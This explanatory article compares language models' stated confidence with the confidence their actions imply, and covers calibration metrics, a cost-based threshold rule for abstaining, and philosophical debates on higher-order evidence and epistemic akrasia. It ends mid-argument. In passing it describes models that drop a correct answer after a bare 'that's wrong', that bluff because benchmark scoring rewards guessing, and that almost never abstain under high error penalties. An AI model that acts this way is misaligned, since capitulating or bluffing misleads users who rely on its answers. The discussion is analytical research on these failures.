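# When a model's stated confidence and its own actions disagree

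## Stated confidence, behavioural confidence and the rule that should connect them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can tell a user how sure it is of an answer, either as a number or in a phrase such as "very likely". This is its stated confidence. It may differ from the model's behavioural confidence, which is the level of confidence implied by choices such as whether to give or withhold an answer, whether to look it up, and whether to keep to it when someone objects.

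Suppose a user asks in which year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and explains that a wrong date would do ten times as much harm as a right one would do good, while "I don't know" would do neither. The model answers 1494 and puts its confidence at 70%. With a 30% chance of the larger harm, it would do better to say "I don't know". By answering, it acts as if it were more confident than it says it is.

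A model can also act less confidently than it speaks. Suppose it states 95% confidence in 1494, the user types "that's wrong" without giving a reason, and the model apologises and switches to 1492. The objection is some evidence, so the model might reasonably lower its confidence a little, but switching implies a drop large enough to make 1492 seem more likely. The 1494 date happens to be right, but that makes no difference to either mismatch. A model that kept asserting 1494 while conceding that it had no good grounds for it would come close to what philosophers call epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while judging that one's evidence does not justify it.

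### Where the numbers come from

Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for later work. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers, and the stated confidence stayed moderately accurate on kinds of problem it had not been trained on. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities large models assigned to multiple-choice answers matched their success rates well, provided the options were labelled with letters.

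The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked models to answer four-option questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 meant certainty and 25 a random guess. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten verbal labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. Asking works on any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot see, but the wording of the prompt can affect the result. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put remarks expressing an attitude, such as approval, before the question. These remarks could raise stated confidence without bringing it any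 closer to the models' internal probabilities.

Those internal probabilities give a second measure of confidence, called token-probability confidence. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If "1494" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability is 0.72. Long answers get small products just because they are long, so researchers often take a geometric mean over the tokens, which here is about 0.85. Lin and colleagues pointed out a harder problem. The probability applies to a specific string of words, so "1494" and "the year was 1494" split the probability between them even though they make the same claim.

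Lettered options avoid the split, and so does a method that Kadavath and colleagues used. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and read off the probability of "True". Reasoning aloud causes a different problem. If the model has already written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" on the next line reflects that sentence, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) noted in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

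Repeated sampling measures confidence without access to the model's internals. A researcher asks the same question ten times with some randomness switched on, and if seven runs give 1494, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Free text needs an extra step, because ten runs may word the same answer in ten different ways. Zhang and colleagues took five responses per prompt, used a second model to group those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy over the groups. This "semantic entropy" is zero when all the responses mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge.

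Choices are the most indirect evidence of a model's confidence. A single choice gives only a bound, since a model that takes a bet at given odds acts as if its confidence were at least high enough to make the bet worthwhile. Several choices at different odds narrow the range. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases, such as whether a given patient should have a test for kidney disease, and estimated the single degree of belief that best explained the whole set of responses. Any such inference needs an assumption about what the model is trying to achieve. Weaker models in the study often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was posed as a bet, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is a defect or ordinary risk aversion.

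### Calibration, expected calibration error and AUROC

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so nobody can call the 70% on the Tordesillas question calibrated or miscalibrated by itself.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the match into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

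ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 26 are right. The accuracies are 75% and 65%, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfect score is zero, though the result depends somewhat on the choice of bin boundaries.

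It also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This imaginary model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and real models do the same. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The models' stated confidence rose too little as a wider margin made the task easier. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

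A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The imaginary model is right 71 times in 100, so if it stated 71% on every question, its ECE would be exactly zero. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, as does stating 71% every time, since ties count half. Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence can ruin a model's calibration but doesn't change its AUROC.

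The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options, with a stated confidence of 25% each time, gives a score of 0.1875.

By these measures, the better models of early 2026 did fairly well, but results varied widely. On the 200 unpublished questions of ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086 respectively. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, and five of the fifteen models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and says so. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.7% against 76.0%) but was not better calibrated. A quarter of the questions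 were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, so the scores should not be applied to ordinary use. Developers seldom publish calibration figures of their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

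### The threshold rule

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs. In the set-up of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's confidence is c, the expected score from answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ

and answering is worthwhile when this is at least zero. Multiplying out gives c + cλ ≥ λ, and therefore

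c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

For the Tordesillas question λ was 10, so the threshold was 10/11, or about 0.91. Answering at 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, while answering at 95% has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. A model that doesn't answer at 95% forgoes that expected gain.

| Cost of an error (λ) | Threshold | Expected score at 70% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
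| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −2.30 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −29.30 | −4.05 |

The loss from a wrong decision, which Wang and colleagues call regret, is (1 + λ) times the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold. Regret is therefore small when confidence is close to the threshold, and large when the model answers with confidence far below a high threshold. A model that is 70% confident is reckless to answer at λ = 10 but over-cautious to abstain at λ = 1.

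The top row of the table describes most benchmarks. They give nothing for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring teaches models to bluff. They propose telling the model its threshold in the prompt: answer only if you are more than t confident, since mistakes cost t/(1 − t) points. It is the same rule solved for the penalty, and a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

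The rule also applies to bets. A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses 1 if it does not is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1), so at odds of four to one the threshold is 20%. Smolin and Wilder used this equivalence to present the same decision in three forms: an instructed threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet.

The derivation assumes that the agent wants the highest average score and is indifferent to variance, that the stakes are as stated, and that c is the agent's actual confidence. Users rarely state λ, so a model in ordinary use has to guess it from the situation. For example, a wrong date in a pub quiz and a wrong dose on a prescription call for very different thresholds. An experimenter who uses the stated confidence as c is assuming that it reports something the model could act on. The rule specifies how the agent should act given its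 confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate.

### Words against accuracy, internal signals and acts

Papers on model confidence often conflate three comparisons that need different data. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy measures calibration in the strict sense and requires an answer key. Comparing stated confidence with internal signals requires token probabilities or repeated samples, but not the correct answers. Comparing stated confidence with the model's actions requires a decision whose stakes are known.

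A model can be perfectly calibrated and still act badly on its stated confidence. Suppose it answers 100 questions, states 70% confidence in each answer, and gets 70 right. Its ECE is zero. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points, the model should abstain every time under the threshold rule and score 0. If it answers every time, it scores 70 − 30 × 10 = −230.

A second model also gets 70 right but states 95% confidence throughout. It too answers everything and finishes on −230, but its actions are consistent with its stated confidence, because 95% is above the threshold. Its problem is that 95% is too high. The two models can't be distinguished by their scores alone, yet they need different fixes, because better calibration would help the second and do nothing for the first.

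Agreement between stated confidence and internal signals is a separate matter. Lin and colleagues observed that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's "beliefs". Agreement can mean that the two measures rise and fall together, or that their values match. Stated figures of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are perfectly correlated with internal ones of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, but each is 0.3 higher. Across 30 openly available models, Zhang and colleagues found that the two measures were only weakly correlated from one question to the next, with an average correlation of 0.135. They do not treat the internal probability as the true one, so the result leaves open which measure deserves more trust.

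The evidence is divided on whether models act in line with their stated confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' confidence with their bets, their use of a search tool and their reaction to being challenged, scoring consistency from −1 to +1. Stated confidence had a low average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, but a consistency of only 0.361. Token probabilities were far worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.428, but more consistent with the models' actions, at 0.472. Sampling did best on both measures, with 0.117 and 0.614. This ranking is somewhat uncertain because the methods were tested on different tasks. Stated confidence was scored on bets and searches, and sampling only on challenged answers. A firmer result is that, within each experiment, better calibrated models were hardly more consistent than the others,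 with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency.

Those models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones seem to do better. Smolin and Wilder found that in the most capable models they tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief they inferred from all the other responses. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, also switched from one option to the other close to the threshold in its instructions. But those thresholds were between 5% and 33%, so the rule required models to act even on modest probabilities. A penalty of 10 raises the threshold to 91%, so a model should abstain unless it is very confident. The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never abstained at that penalty, though their stated confidence was often good enough to determine when they should.

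## Epistemic akrasia and evidence about one's own reliability

The threshold rule applies to whatever confidence an agent has. Philosophers have debated since the mid-2000s the separate question of how confident an agent should be after learning that its reasoning may be faulty, mostly using the example of a pilot who may be short of oxygen.

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) gives an early version of the following case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* adds figures. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer, yes or no, to degree 0.99, but she has to calculate to find out which. She concludes that she has enough, and her calculation is sound. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can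 impair a person's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

The gauges and maps are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether there is enough fuel. The altitude is higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether Aisha's reasoning about the fuel is reliable, but not on how much fuel is in the tank. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) shows the same contrast with a weather example. A new forecast may give me reason to doubt that tomorrow will be sunny, and so may the discovery that I have always been too optimistic about the weather, but the discovery is relevant to tomorrow's weather only because it bears on how reliable my predictions are.

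How Aisha responds can matter a great deal. Suppose that running out of fuel over the Pacific would be 50 times as bad as arriving would be good, and that turning back counts as zero. Flying on is then better than turning back only if her confidence that she will arrive is above 50/51, or about 0.98. The expected score of flying on is 0.99 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 at 0.99 confidence, and −24.5 at 0.5.

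### Undercutting and the red light

Evidence can weaken the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Suppose a wall looks red, and I then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp isn't evidence that the wall is some other colour, but a white wall would also look red under it, so I can no longer infer much about the wall's colour from how it looks. Philosophers call this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater because it weakens the link between my original evidence and my conclusion.

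Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that Aisha's evidence about her altitude works differently from evidence about the lamp, though the two seem alike. Someone who learns about the lamp can still think that red-looking things are generally red, and that she judged sensibly before she knew. But if Aisha takes the risk of hypoxia seriously, she must doubt whether her gauges and maps ever supported her conclusion.

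Christensen agrees with Feldman that the cases differ but disagrees about how. In his counterexample, a witness sees a yellow Hummer near a murder, and the police suspect Jocko because he drives one. They then learn that Jocko's car was repossessed a month earlier. This is ordinary undercutting, yet it leaves no general link between yellow Hummers and Jocko's guilt. For Christensen, the difference is that the police can give all their evidence its full weight, including the repossession, and reach a new conclusion, whereas Aisha would still conclude that she had enough fuel if she did the same.

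Smithies makes the point with probabilities in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*. Suppose a plane has 200 gallons of fuel, flies 12 miles on each gallon and has 2,300 miles to go. It can fly 2,400 miles, so these premises entail that it has enough fuel. Adding the premise that the pilot is hypoxic doesn't change this, because extra premises never break an entailment. The probability that the plane has enough fuel, given the premises, is 1 either way. In the wall example, by contrast, taking the lamp into account lowers the probability that the wall is red.

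Higher-order evidence also matters to some people and not to others. A friend on the ground who has the same readings and knows how high Aisha is flying has no reason to doubt her own calculation, whereas the lamp matters to anyone looking at the wall. Even Aisha can take the friend's view before take-off. If someone asks her then whether certain readings, together with hypoxia, would mean that she had enough fuel, she can work out that they would. Yet when she learns in the air that she has those readings and hypoxia, she seems to have reason for doubt. Christensen grants that a formal theory might explain this by counting her knowledge of the time as part of her evidence, but there is no similar change with the lamp. Someone who hears beforehand that the wall will look red under a red light is as unsure of its colour before she sees it as she is afterwards.

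### What the ban on akrasia requires

Epistemic akrasia is believing something while judging that one's evidence does not justify it. The name comes from practical akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment about what one should do. If Aisha remains confident about the fuel, she is only a borderline case of epistemic akrasia, because she thinks there is an even chance that her evidence supports her conclusion.

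Sophie Horowitz gives a clearer case, which Leon retells in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*. Sam, a detective, is working late at night on a jewel theft and correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy is the thief. His partner Alex then tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy on nine of the last ten occasions, so his evidence probably doesn't point to Lucy. Sam has good reason to trust Alex. If he accepts Alex's claim about the evidence and still believes that Lucy did it, he is akratic.

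Self-doubt isn't always akrasia. Smithies describes a mother who believes her son is innocent of a crime and knows good evidence supports her, but suspects that she believes it out of wishful thinking. She doubts only her motives, so she can consistently think that she believes the right thing for the wrong reasons.

Many philosophers hold that akrasia is irrational, but this can mean two things. The wide-scope requirement is not to hold the pair, that is, not to believe something while judging the belief unjustified. The narrow-scope requirement is to give up the belief if one judges it unjustified. With B for the belief and J for the judgment against it, they are:

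Wide scope: it is required that not (B and J)

Narrow scope: if J, it is required that not B

Sam can meet the wide-scope requirement by ceasing to believe that Lucy is guilty or by rejecting Alex's view of the evidence. Under the narrow-scope requirement, he must give up the belief as long as he accepts her view. The narrow-scope requirement is implausible when the judgment about the evidence is foolish. If a horoscope persuades a doctor that the evidence linking smoking to cancer is worthless, she shouldn't respond by giving up her belief in the link. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends only the wide-scope requirement, on which an akratic state of mind has a flaw in the belief, the judgment or the combination.

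There are three main answers to what Aisha should think.

| Answer | Confidence that she has enough fuel | Confidence that her evidence supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat: lower the belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Level-splitting: keep the belief and the doubt | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Steadfast: dismiss the doubt | 0.99 | close to 1 |

The defeat and steadfast answers both satisfy the wide-scope requirement, so choosing between them takes a further argument. Level-splitters reject the requirement, at least as a rule without exceptions.

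### Lowering the belief

On the defeat view, the risk of hypoxia removes Aisha's justification for confidence. The figure of 0.50 comes from averaging. If her evidence is equally likely to support 0.99 and 0.01 confidence that she has enough fuel, her confidence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Elga holds that she should become much less confident even if the altitude hasn't affected her and she has calculated flawlessly. She has evidence that she reasoned in a way she would reject, and she can't tell by introspection whether she did.

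Christensen's main example is an experiment on a drug that ruins people's ability to solve logic puzzles while leaving them feeling normal. The drug affects 80% of people, who almost always get the puzzles wrong. A volunteer drinks some coffee and tries a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, and is sure of it. Then the experimenters tell him the drug was in the coffee.

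He happens to be immune. Christensen asks whether the volunteer could still reasonably bet heavily on his answer. If the answer had been the right dose for a critically ill patient, Christensen thinks the volunteer could not prescribe it without asking someone to check, and infers that his confidence should fall. High stakes might call for a second opinion even when confidence is high, but the stakes are low in another of Christensen's examples, where two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. They have been right equally often when they disagreed before, and it seems wrong for either to remain sure.

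Christensen also asks what the volunteer could conclude if he kept trusting his reasoning. The volunteer could argue that he must be immune to the drug, because it nearly always produces wrong answers and his answer is correct. But he has watched videos of drugged people who were just as sure of absurd answers, and we can imagine them claiming immunity in the same way. Although his argument has true premises and a true conclusion, he has no right to be confident of it.

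To rule out such arguments, many defenders of defeat adopt an Independence principle, which says that people should set aside their reasoning when assessing whether it is reliable. Elga applied a strong version to disagreement in 2007. On this version, my confidence that I am right should equal the confidence I would have had before thinking the question through, given what I know of the circumstances. For Aisha, that confidence is one half. In the 2010 paper, Christensen argues only that people must set aside, or "bracket", their original reasons to some extent. He reports that some people think the volunteer in the drug case should be no more than 20% confident, some think he should remain fully confident, and others favor a figure in between.

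### Keeping both, and the bootstrapping objection

Level-splitters think that Aisha should believe what her first-order evidence supports about the fuel and what her higher-order evidence supports about her reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coates, Lasonen-Aarnio, Weatherson and Williamson have all defended such a view. The view is attractive because Aisha doesn't have to ignore any of her evidence. Her readings still show that she has enough fuel, and the altitude still gives her reason to doubt her calculation.

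There is also a more general argument that akrasia can be rational. People can have justified false beliefs about the weather, history or medicine, so it seems they could also have them about what they ought to believe. *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014) points out that this would be impossible if akrasia were always irrational. In Sam's case, Alex's testimony seems to justify Sam in believing that his evidence doesn't support Lucy's guilt. If the evidence does support it, he seems to be justified in believing both that Lucy is guilty and that his evidence doesn't support her guilt.

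In an example from Williamson, which Leon also describes, a woman knows each of many claims and competently deduces, over many steps, that all of them are true. But people often make mistakes in long deductions, so it is highly probable, on her evidence, that she has made one and doesn't know the conclusion. Williamson holds that she knows it nonetheless.

Weatherson argues from the case of Frances, a student who rightly believes that one may lie to prevent a murder, until brilliant professors give her strong reasons to think that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that she should lie, and that she should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum objects that the professors' expertise is as much a reason to follow their advice as to believe it. If their advice isn't good enough to guide what Frances does, Weatherson needs to explain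 why she should believe it.

Horowitz (2014) raises a different objection in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, arguing that akrasia licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. The Stanford Encyclopedia outlines her best-known example, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Suppose Aisha makes ten flights, and on each she does a fuel calculation at an altitude where pilots get half of such calculations wrong.

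1. On the first flight she calculates that she has enough fuel, and believes it with 0.99 confidence, as level-splitters say she may.
2. She knows that her calculation gave this answer.
3. From these two beliefs she infers that her calculation was right.
4. She does the same on the other nine flights, and can be about 90% confident (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) that she got all ten right.
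5. A pilot who is right half the time would get ten out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so Aisha concludes that the altitude doesn't affect her.

She has never measured the fuel left after landing or asked anyone to check a calculation. She has only compared each answer with itself, so she was bound to count every one as correct. A pilot who really was hypoxic could get ten answers wrong and have the same perfect record.

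A level-splitter has to find a mistake in this argument. The second step is only memory and the rest is simple inference, so the mistake seems most likely to be in the first step's belief. Smithies holds that if someone may rationally believe something, she may also use it as a premise. This would rule out letting Aisha keep the belief but forbidding her to reason from it. Similarly, it would be odd if a pilot could hold a belief about her fuel but not use it to plan her route.

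Horowitz raises a related worry about Sam. If he believes that Lucy is guilty and that his evidence points elsewhere, he seems committed to thinking that the evidence is misleading and that he reached the truth by luck. But learning that he reasons badly at night gives him no reason to think that his evidence is misleading. Leon replies that Sam could leave open which way the evidence points, or become less confident that Lucy is guilty. Becoming less confident would mean giving up level-splitting. Leaving the question open avoids the strange belief about luck but doesn't stop the bootstrapping, which needs only Sam's belief about Lucy and his memory of having reached it.

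### Dismissing the doubt

A steadfast pilot doesn't need ten flights to conclude that her reasoning is reliable. She remains confident about the fuel, and confident that her evidence supports this, even though the altitude may be impairing her reasoning. Although this seems reckless, especially with passengers on board, a powerful argument for the position starts from the ban on akrasia.

Titelbaum argues that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". He limits this claim to truths that a person could work out by thinking, and excludes misreading a gauge or forgetting what one believes. Suppose that Sam's situation requires him to believe that Lucy is guilty, but also permits him to believe that rationality forbids this. No state of mind that includes the second belief can be permitted. If it leaves out the belief in Lucy's guilt, it lacks something that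 his situation requires. If it includes that belief, it is akratic, which rationality also forbids. Rationality therefore can't require a belief and also permit the judgment that the belief is forbidden.

Level-splitters must reject the premise that akrasia is always irrational. But defenders of defeat can accept the whole argument, because they think that Alex's testimony has changed what Sam's situation requires. Sam no longer has to believe that Lucy is guilty, so the contradiction never arises. Titelbaum needs a wider claim to reach the steadfast conclusion, so he argues that rationality never permits false beliefs about what any situation requires, including situations other than one's own. Sam would then make a rational mistake if he came to believe that his evidence before Alex spoke hadn't required him to believe that Lucy is guilty. Titelbaum infers that when two equally able and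 well-informed people disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should not change their belief. Tal also appeals in part to the irrationality of akrasia in a 2021 defence of the steadfast view.

Another argument for steadfastness doesn't involve akrasia. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes on his blog that there can be no evidence against 23 × 17 = 391. The equation has a probability of 1 whatever else one learns, so someone who proportions her beliefs to her evidence must remain certain of it, even after hearing that she is bad at arithmetic. This describes an ideal calculator well, but it is hard advice for anyone else to follow, because a person who has wrongly arrived at 381 will also think the answer is beyond doubt.

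Smithies tries to allow for both points. He holds that Aisha's total evidence still supports her conclusion and makes that support certain. Her evidence can mislead her about how well she has responded to it, but never about what it supports. But he also thinks that a human pilot who dismisses the risk of hypoxia is irrational and doesn't know that she has enough fuel. In his view, a justified belief must come from a disposition to follow the evidence, and hers comes from a stubbornness that would also lead her to ignore a co-pilot who had spotted a real mistake. Human beings, unlike an ideally rational pilot, can't hold firm only when they are right.

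Smithies is therefore steadfast about what the evidence supports, but agrees with defenders of defeat that a real pilot shouldn't carry on as before. He thinks the problem is how she holds the belief. Lasonen-Aarnio also criticises the stubborn pilot's dispositions, but allows that the pilot may keep her knowledge.

### The price of defeat

The defeat view gives the most natural verdict on Aisha, but it requires her to set good evidence aside. Suppose her readings entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail this after she notices the altitude. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, it requires her to believe she has enough fuel. On the defeat view, it also requires her not to believe this.

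Christensen accepts the conflict. He compares it to breaking a promise in order to relieve someone's suffering, which may be right even though keeping promises still matters. Similarly, Aisha's best response may be to lower her confidence, although something is lost when she can't follow reasoning that is in fact sound. Knoks develops this kind of view in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* by giving up the assumption that the requirements of rationality are strict.

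Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any set of rules can make room for such exceptions. We might say that Aisha should believe what her evidence entails unless she has reason to distrust her reasoning. But she could also have reason to distrust her application of that rule, which would then need a further exception, and so on. The regress stops only if some rule holds whatever doubts she has about it, and Lasonen-Aarnio asks why we shouldn't say the same of the first rule.

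Thomas Kelly objects that setting evidence aside makes rationality too easy. If one pilot calculates correctly and another makes a mistake, and both then notice their altitude and lower their confidence to 50%, the second pilot's mistake seems no longer to matter. Christensen replies that we can still distinguish them, because only the first pilot handled every step properly.

Horowitz opposes akrasia, but she and Miriam Schoenfield both point out that higher-order evidence is predictably misleading for an ideal reasoner. Someone who always judges her first-order evidence correctly can expect to become less accurate by taking self-doubt into account. Brier scores, where lower is better, show how much this depends on the reasoner. If all the pilots at Aisha's altitude remain 99% confident in their answers and half are right, the right ones score 0.0001 and the wrong ones 0.9801, an average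 of about 0.49. If they all drop to 50%, everyone scores 0.25. Self-doubt therefore improves the group's average but worsens the score of each pilot who calculated correctly, and Aisha doesn't know whether she is one of them.

If a person may trust her reasoning only when she has independent grounds to do so, she will have to doubt a great deal. Someone who set aside all her moral beliefs, for instance, would have no basis for judging whether they were reliable. Christensen and Katia Vavova prefer a weaker principle, on which she should revise her beliefs only if she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. The 50% success rate gives Aisha a strong reason for doubt that doesn't depend on her calculation.

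The defeat principle can also undermine itself. Suppose Aisha accepts it, then learns that philosophers as able as she is have studied the arguments and rejected it. Their disagreement is higher-order evidence about her own reasoning, so the principle implies that she should lose confidence in it. But if she gives it up, she loses that reason to doubt it. She might then accept it again, and the same disagreement would give her the same reason to doubt it. Elga faced a similar problem when he argued for giving equal weight to the opinions of equally reliable people and found that many of his peers disagreed.

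Elga's answer was to exempt the principle from its own scope. Titelbaum shows that quite ordinary rules have the same problem, so this is less like special pleading than it can look. Suppose a rule requires people to believe what reliable sources say, and a reliable source says that nobody should ever believe what sources say. The rule then requires them to believe that they shouldn't follow it. Exempting each rule from itself doesn't solve the problem, because several rules can combine to undermine one of them. Imagine that a reliable source tells Aisha, "Either nobody should believe testimony, or you have no hands." She can see her hands, so by trusting the source, her eyes and simple logic, she concludes that nobody should believe testimony. For Titelbaum, this is a reason to deny that evidence can ever justify false beliefs about what rationality requires.

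Other defenders of defeat say that one's attitude to the principle needn't be a belief. A third reply, from Christensen, is that the principle is true and applies even to people who have good reason to doubt it. On this view, Aisha should lower her confidence about the fuel because of the altitude, and also suspect, because of the other philosophers, that doing so is irrational. This breaks the loop but leaves her in a state of epistemic akrasia, which Christensen accepts can be rational.

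## When a mismatch between belief and self-assessment can be rational

People can doubt their own confidence without being akratic. In an example from *Rational Reflection* (Christensen, 2010), Ava is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. She doubts that 70% is exactly what her evidence supports, because wishful thinking or protective pessimism may have affected her. But she can't say in which direction. This seems perfectly reasonable. Brayden, a staunch Republican, is also 70% confident, but then gets good psychological evidence that he almost always overestimates the chance of unpleasant outcomes and never underestimates it. He now has reason to think 70% is too high, so it seems he should lower his confidence.

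Christensen considers a principle that would explain the difference. Let Cr stand for a person's credences, meaning her degrees of confidence expressed as probabilities, and Pr for the ideal credences, those that would be most rational for someone in her situation. Rational Reflection says that for any claim A and number n:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

The bar means "supposing that", so supposing that the ideal credence in A is n, her own credence in A should be n. If she doesn't know the ideal credence, hers should be the average of the values it might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Ava thinks the ideal is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.6, the average is 0.7 and she can keep her credence at 0.7. If Brayden thinks it is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5, he should lower his to 0.6. The same averaging gave 0.5 for Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia. The principle therefore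 allows a good deal of self-doubt, as long as the possibility that a person's credence is too high balances the possibility that it is too low.

### The unmarked clock

Christensen tests the principle on a case he adapted from Timothy Williamson. Chloe is looking at a clock that has no numbers and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20, but she can't see well enough to be sure. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, her ideal credences are 0.6 for its true position and 0.2 for each adjacent minute. (Christensen's own figures spread more widely.) Chloe knows how the clock works and which credences would be ideal for each position of the hand. Her actual credences are ideal, with 0.6 for 20 and 0.2 each for 19 and 21.

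If the hand is at 20, then 0.6 is the ideal credence in 20. But if it is at 19 or 21, the ideal credence in 20 is only 0.2. Her expectation of the ideal credence is therefore

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

Chloe should think that her credence of 0.6 may be too high and can't be too low. Her situation sounds like Brayden's, but her credence is exactly right.

Suppose she tries to obey Rational Reflection by adopting the expected ideal credence for every minute. Her credence in 20 drops to 0.44, with 0.24 for each neighbour and 0.04 for each of 18 and 22. By these new credences, the expected ideal credence in 20 is 0.36, so she has to lower hers again. She can stop only when she gives all sixty minutes the same credence, as if she had never looked. She would also expect the first step to make her less accurate. By her original credences, the expected Brier score for "the hand is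 at 20", where lower is better, is 0.24 if she stays at 0.6 and about 0.27 if she moves to 0.44.

Perhaps the supposed ideal is wrong, and Chloe should be certain that the hand is at 20. Christensen replied that even if she never misreads a clock, she has no grounds for being certain that she never does. He hoped for a better principle, but was prepared to accept that Chloe can't satisfy every ideal of rationality at once.

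### New Rational Reflection

Adam Elga proposed a better principle in 2013. His starting point is that learning which credences are ideal can itself be evidence. The ideal credence in 20 is 0.6 only if the hand is at 20. Supposing that it is 0.6, Chloe should therefore be certain that the hand is at 20, whereas Rational Reflection tells her to be 60% confident. Elga's New Rational Reflection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation, adds the same information to both sides:

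Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal)

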